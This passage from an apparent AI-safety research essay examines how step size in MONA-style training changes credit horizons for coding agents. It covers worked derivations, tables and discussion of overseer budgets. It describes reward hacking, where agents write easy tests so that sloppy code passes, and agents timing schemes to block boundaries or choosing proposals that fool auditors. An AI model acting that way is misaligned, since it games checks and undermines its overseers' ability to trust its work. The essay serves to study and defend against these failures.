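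The second sum depends on the computer and not on the model's parameters θ, so it drops out of the gradient:

∇ log P(block) = Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Ren and colleagues prove this identity for the tokens of a single turn, which have no tool results between them. Together, the two results imply that the gradient for a block is the sum of the gradients for its 40,000 tokens.

Now suppose that training treats the block as a single action. The training program adds up the rewards within the block to get R, ignores everything after the block, and updates the model with

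R · ∇ log P(block) = Σᵢ R · ∇ log π(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Every call in the block gets the full reward R as its weight.

A program that treats each call as a step, with γ = 1 and a cut at the end of the block, would weight call i by the rewards from call i to call 20. The only difference is the rewards that came before call i. The agent can no longer change those when it chooses call i, so they multiply a quantity that averages zero:

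Σₐ π(a | hᵢ) ∇ log π(a | hᵢ) = Σₐ ∇π(a | hᵢ) = ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over every call the agent could have made, and the last step holds because probabilities add up to 1. The two programs therefore make the same update on average, and they make the same update in every attempt if the block's only reward comes at its end. PPO's limits on update size can make the two differ in practice, but these limits don't change which rewards count.

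Training on one block at a time is therefore call-by-call training that doesn't discount rewards within the block and ignores rewards after it. The table shows how late a reward can come and still reinforce a call.

| Step | Steps in the episode | Delay for the first call in a step | Delay for the last call | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 120 | 0 calls | 0 calls | 0 calls |
| Block of 20 calls | 6 | 19 calls | 0 calls | 9.5 calls |
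| Half the episode | 2 | 59 calls | 0 calls | 29.5 calls |
| Whole episode | 1 | 119 calls | 0 calls | 59.5 calls |

The last row is the limiting case from the background section, where "one-step" training is full training on the outcome.

A reported γ of 0 isn't enough to tell which row applies. If each token is a step, the final test result would reinforce only the last of the 240,000 tokens, but if the whole episode is one step, a γ of 0 would have no effect.

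One program can also use different steps for different parts of the reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many PPO programs subtract this penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while many GRPO programs keep it as a separate term for each token. In the first case, with γ = 1, an early token's credit includes the penalties on later tokens. In the second, the only penalty that counts toward a token's credit is its own, so training is myopic about the penalty but not about the outcome, which still reinforces the whole response.

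*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes step length adjustable. Each step is a "macro action", a run of tokens such as a fixed number of consecutive tokens or a grammatical phrase. Rewards inside a macro action count in full, and a separate discount factor applies to whatever follows. A length of one gives ordinary token-level training, and an unlimited length makes the whole response a single step. If the separate discount factor were 0, the method would be the block-by-block training derived above.

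Chai and colleagues call token-level decisions "short-sighted" and macro actions "long-sighted". Both kinds of training in their set-up count later rewards, so the terms refer to how many decisions separate an action from its reward. Training with macro actions also matched ordinary PPO's results 1.7 to 2 times faster, which gives developers a reason unrelated to safety to enlarge steps. If they also stop credit from passing between steps, enlarging the steps lengthens the credit horizon.

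### A fixed cut and a sliding window

A cut at the edge of a block stays where it is, unlike a 20-call window that slides forward with each call.

| Call | Last reward that counts, fixed cut | Last reward that counts, sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call 20 | Call 20 |
| 5 | Call 20 | Call 24 |
| 18 | Call 20 | Call 37 |
| 20 | Call 20 | Call 39 |
| 21 | Call 40 | Call 40 |

Fixed 20-call blocks and a sliding window both reinforce writing weak tests at call 5 when sloppy code passes them at call 18. If the agent did the same things at calls 15 and 28, a block boundary would separate them, but the sliding window would still connect them. With fixed blocks, a reward that comes 13 calls after its cause lands in the same block for only 7 of the 20 possible starting positions, or 35%. This gives less protection than the figure suggests, because training reinforces the scheme whenever both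 steps fit in one block. An agent that can tell where its blocks begin could learn to start such schemes early in a block.

The fixed cut does have the advantage that a reward outside a call's horizon cannot affect that call, as it can with a sliding window. In the earlier example with a two-call window, the agent settled for file Y and its 0.5 points at call 5 because 3 points were available at call 7.

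If calls 5 and 6 instead form a fixed two-call block, training counts rewards up to the same moment for both calls. The agent opens file X and takes the 1 point at call 6. MONA's incentive theorem then applies to the block as a whole, so training gives the agent an incentive at every call to control what happens in the rest of the block, but no incentive to control anything after it.

Heath's formula for MONA's objective differs from the code that implements it. The formula sums over the next h steps from each action, which is a sliding window. The code repacks the recorded attempts into sub-episodes of limited length, which puts the cuts at fixed places. The two agree at h = 1. At h = 4, the other short horizon in Heath's experiments, a sliding window gives each action credit for three later scores, while a four-step sub-episode gives each action credit for an average of 1.5.

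### Merging two steps into one

Merging steps can reverse what training favours even if every score stays the same. In MONA's test-writing experiment, the score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the code. The table uses that weight with invented scores. Thorough tests score slightly higher than easy ones, but they make it harder to write code that passes.

| Tests | Test score | Code score | Reward for writing the tests, as a separate step | Reward for tests and code, as one step |
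|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.095 | 0.095 + 0.6 = 0.695 |
| Easy | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.090 | 0.090 + 1.0 = 1.090 |

With separate steps, training favours thorough tests by 0.005 points. With a single merged step, it favours easy tests by 0.395 points.

For these scores, this reversal follows from the derivation alone. It also fits the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. Their ordinary training credited the tests with the code score, which gives the same objective as a merged step if γ is 1, and the agents trained this way learned to write easy tests.

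In this example, the test-writing step must get almost no credit for the code score. The two code scores differ by 0.4, so easy tests would earn the higher reward if that step got credit for just over 1.25% of the code score. Even a discount factor as low as 0.02 between the two steps would therefore not be an adequate substitute for 0.

A better judge can't make the merged step favour thorough tests either. If the judge recognized the easy tests and scored them 0, the merged step would still earn 1.0 with easy tests and 0.695 with thorough ones. With separate steps, the same improvement in the judge would widen the margin in favour of thorough tests from 0.005 to 0.095. The judge's score decides which tests earn more when the steps are separate, but in the merged step it is outweighed by a much larger reward that the tests themselves help to determine.

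Developers who foresaw this scheme could place a block boundary between writing the tests and writing the code. But MONA is supposed to work against schemes that nobody foresees, so its users can't count on having put the boundaries in the right places.

### Long runs with one reward

Training on final outcomes is the extreme case of merging, and it is common for software agents. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on credit assignment for these agents, says that reinforcement learning on long software tasks typically gives the whole attempt one reward, based on the final patch's test result. According to Zhang, agents' attempts usually take 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

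A pass-or-fail reward gives the training program very little information about a long task. *T1* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model on Linux terminal tasks, which can involve searching hundreds of commits for the one that introduced a bug. A batch of attempts took hundreds of hours of computer time, and each attempt produced a single bit, success or failure. In the first round of training with this reward, the model never did better than the version trained by imitation.

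Graded rewards can work over long attempts. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to reproduce research papers by writing and running the code for their experiments. A judge model scored the code against a detailed list of requirements. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on PaperBench, a set of such tasks, from 55.9 to 62.6. The model already averaged 733 turns per attempt before this stage. The graded score may explain why this training succeeded where *T1*'s first round failed, but the models and tasks also differed.

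A full attempt at one of these tasks can take more than 12 hours, so Liu, Ma and colleagues stopped attempts at a time limit, which they raised in stages. Each increase lengthened both the episode and the credit horizon. Because the attempts were also too long for the model's context, the training program split them into overlapping pieces. *KLong* uses the judge's score of the code as the reward for these pieces, so credit can still reach the beginning of the attempt. MONA's implementation also splits attempts, into one-step episodes, but it gives each episode only its own reward and approval.

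Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described a similar arrangement for its model Composer in March 2026. When an attempt gets long, Composer summarizes its work and continues from the summary, so one attempt becomes a chain of several generations. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries. Training therefore reinforces summaries that helped later work succeed and discourages those that lost critical information.

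A developer who cut credit at each summary would lose this effect. Suppose the coding agent writes a summary as the last action of every block. The first call in the block gets credit for a reward 19 calls later, but the summary, which is meant to help later blocks, gets no credit for their rewards. The overseer would have to judge whether the summary contained what the agent would need later. If the overseer scored only the block's code, training would not reward the agent for mentioning the function it had renamed at call 3.

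### What MONA counts as one step

In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent either receives a reward or gets feedback from its environment that it could use to choose what to do next. The coding agent can use each tool result when it writes its next call, so by this definition each call is a step and a block of 20 calls is 20 steps.

*SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, draws its boundaries in nearly the same way, for a technical reason. It restarts attempts from intermediate points and places the boundaries only between turns. A turn can contain several tool calls, and the agent commits to all of them before it sees any result. Stopping partway through a turn would leave the files in a state that matched no point at which the agent could make a new decision.

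Even a step that meets the footnote's definition can be long. In the test-writing experiment, MONA was myopic across turns but not across the tokens within a turn. Each of the two steps could contain up to 4,096 tokens, and the score for the finished text reinforced the first token as well as the last.

Farquhar and colleagues don't always follow the footnote. In their inconclusive auction experiment, each agent learned from one auction at a time, and an auction could last any number of turns. The agents saw each other's bids during the auction, so the unit that the paper calls myopic contained many responses from the environment.

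In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, recommended even larger steps. A reader had asked how MONA would train a general agent that uses a computer, and imagined an overseer judging each basic action. Shah replied that if an action is only about 10 tokens long, enough for something like "click this button", each step should contain perhaps 100 actions.

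That step would have about 1,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the maximum in the test-writing experiment. But a computer's screen usually changes after a click, so the step would contain around 100 responses from the environment, and according to the footnote there would be a boundary at each one.

The two positions are compatible if the agent issues all 100 clicks without looking at the screen, which makes the step a fixed action chunk. Few tasks on a real computer would allow this. If the agent looks at the screen after each click, the step is a reactive block, and the first click gets credit for a reward 99 clicks later. In the footnote, Farquhar and colleagues give a reason to avoid such blocks. They expect several steps with branching choices to be harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length. Shah's suggestion therefore gives up some of MONA's protection in exchange for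 judgements that an overseer can make in practice.

Defining a step by the environment's responses leaves another gap, because the agent partly decides when those responses come. Suppose one turn may contain several calls, as in *SPROUT*, and the training program scores each turn separately. The agent can then merge two steps by putting the tests and the code in the same turn. With the invented scores above, that turn earns 1.09 points if the tests are easy, while a turn with only thorough tests earns 0.095. Training would then reinforce putting easy tests and the code in one turn.

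In the test-writing experiment, the training program closed this gap by taking only the test code from the model's first output and requesting the solution separately. For a general agent, developers would need a rule such as one call per turn, and they would also have to prevent the agent from getting around it by putting 20 commands in a script.

### How large a step can be

Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it stays safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm.

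Either limit on step length can be the stricter one. A 20-call rewrite of a program in an isolated copy of the files may be harmless but too complicated to judge. Deleting a company's only backup takes one call, and any competent overseer would give it a low score, but only after the backup was gone. If the smallest possible step is already too dangerous, changing the step size doesn't help, so developers would also have to restrict what the agent can do. Farquhar and colleagues say that the harm limit may allow long steps for weak agents. For agents far more capable than people, it may require very short steps, and nobody knows how short they would need to be.

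These limits protect the two assumptions the method depends on, that single steps are easier to evaluate than long plans and that hacks within a single step are usually less dangerous. Both assumptions become less likely to hold as steps grow. If the coding agent had 10 reasonable options at every call, an overseer judging single calls would have 10 possibilities to consider at a time. An overseer judging 20-call blocks would have 10²⁰, and some of them might include early calls that make the later ones look better than they are.

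Very small steps are hard to evaluate. An overseer who sees only the token "def", which begins a function in Python, can't tell whether the function will be any good, and a single click can be almost as uninformative. The compute needed for oversight also rises quickly as steps get smaller. The reader who asked Shah about computer use imagined three models spending 10,000 tokens on a debate about each basic action. The table applies that budget to the coding agent.

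| Step | Judgements per episode | Tokens spent on judging | Judging tokens per token of the agent's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 240,000 | 2.4 billion | 10,000 |
| Turn | 120 | 1.2 million | 5 |
| Block | 6 | 60,000 | 0.25 |
| Whole episode | 1 | 10,000 | 0.04 |

The lower rows use less compute partly because the judging is less thorough. A 10,000-token debate can't examine everything the agent wrote in a 40,000-token block, so developers who choose blocks would probably have to use more compute on each judgement.

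Shah thought the reader's budget was excessive for a weak agent, and that a human overseer or a single language model would be enough. Overseers will make mistakes about small steps, but the agent can often recover. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, the agent can go back at the next step, and the overseer can approve that too. The resulting agent would waste some clicks but still book the table. A mistaken judgement about a block, however, reinforces all 20 of its calls at once.

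Shah also made an exception for computer use to the rule that the overseer must not see what an action led to. He would let the overseer see the immediate result of each step, because this seems safe and would prevent many simple errors. How safe it is depends on the size of the step. After a single click, the overseer sees the next screen, but the immediate result of a 20-call block includes everything that the first call brought about over the following 19. An overseer who sees the code pass its tests at the end of the block may then approve the weak tests that let it pass.

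Developers can reduce the amount of judging without enlarging the steps. Steven Byrnes's essay *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* discusses an earlier version of the idea behind MONA, in which the overseer audits only a small fraction of the steps. If the coding agent's overseer judged 6 randomly chosen calls per episode, it would make as many judgements as with 6 blocks, but the credit horizon would stay at one call. However, the agent would learn from only 5% of the calls in each episode, so training would need more episodes.

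### When coarse steps still make training short-sighted

Coarse-step training is usefully short-sighted if the schemes that worry the developers take longer than one step. For example, during the first step an agent might hide a setting that makes the final tests pass two hours later. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode would be a single step.

Developers can't assume an agent is myopic just because they score blocks separately. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* discusses a test in which, each day, an agent can either take 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day counts as a separate episode, so a myopic agent should take the point.

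In experiments that Carlsmith cites, agents trained with a plain policy gradient took the day's points instead of giving them away. The 10 points left over from the day before don't depend on what the agent does today, so their effect on the update averages out to zero, like that of the earlier rewards in the derivation. But agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, sometimes learned to give the points away about 90% of the time, even though their training also ignored the rewards of later days. An agent that gave yesterday tends to start today with 10 extra points, and if it gives again, Q-learning counts those points towards the value of giving.

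Selection outside the training program can have a similar effect. Carlsmith describes a scheme that trains 1,000 agents over 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. This favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to win that one, even if the training program never does. Developers of the coding agent might train ten versions on separate 20-minute blocks and release the one that passes the most final tests. They would be selecting for success over the full two hours. Carlsmith expects such outer selection to be much weaker than the pressure from the training updates, depending on the details.

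Byrnes's essay proposes that, regardless of how long a step lasts, training should never carry credit through a period in which the agent acts in the real world and the consequences play out. In a version Byrnes attributes to Holden Karnofsky, the AI might think for five hours without internet access or human contact and then propose to send an email. The overseer scores the proposal before anyone sends the email, and that score reinforces only the thinking since the previous proposal. The step is long, but the AI can't seize money or influence during it, so training can't reinforce doing so.

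By that standard, the coding agent's 2,000 tokens of work before each call would be acceptable as one step, but a 20-call block that changed a company's live systems would not. A block that ran entirely in an isolated copy of the files might qualify, but the agent could still write weak tests there and benefit from them later in the same block. Byrnes's criterion is meant to prevent dangerous actions in the outside world, so developers would have to deal with hacks inside the isolated copy by other means, such as shorter steps or a better judge.

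Byrnes also doubts that long isolated steps would keep an agent from becoming far-sighted. To think productively for five hours, the agent must set subgoals, plan ahead, invent new strategies and predict what the auditors will approve of, and training would reinforce all of these skills. If the agent also had a goal that extended beyond the step, it could use the same skills to choose a proposal that looked good to the auditors and began a much longer plan.
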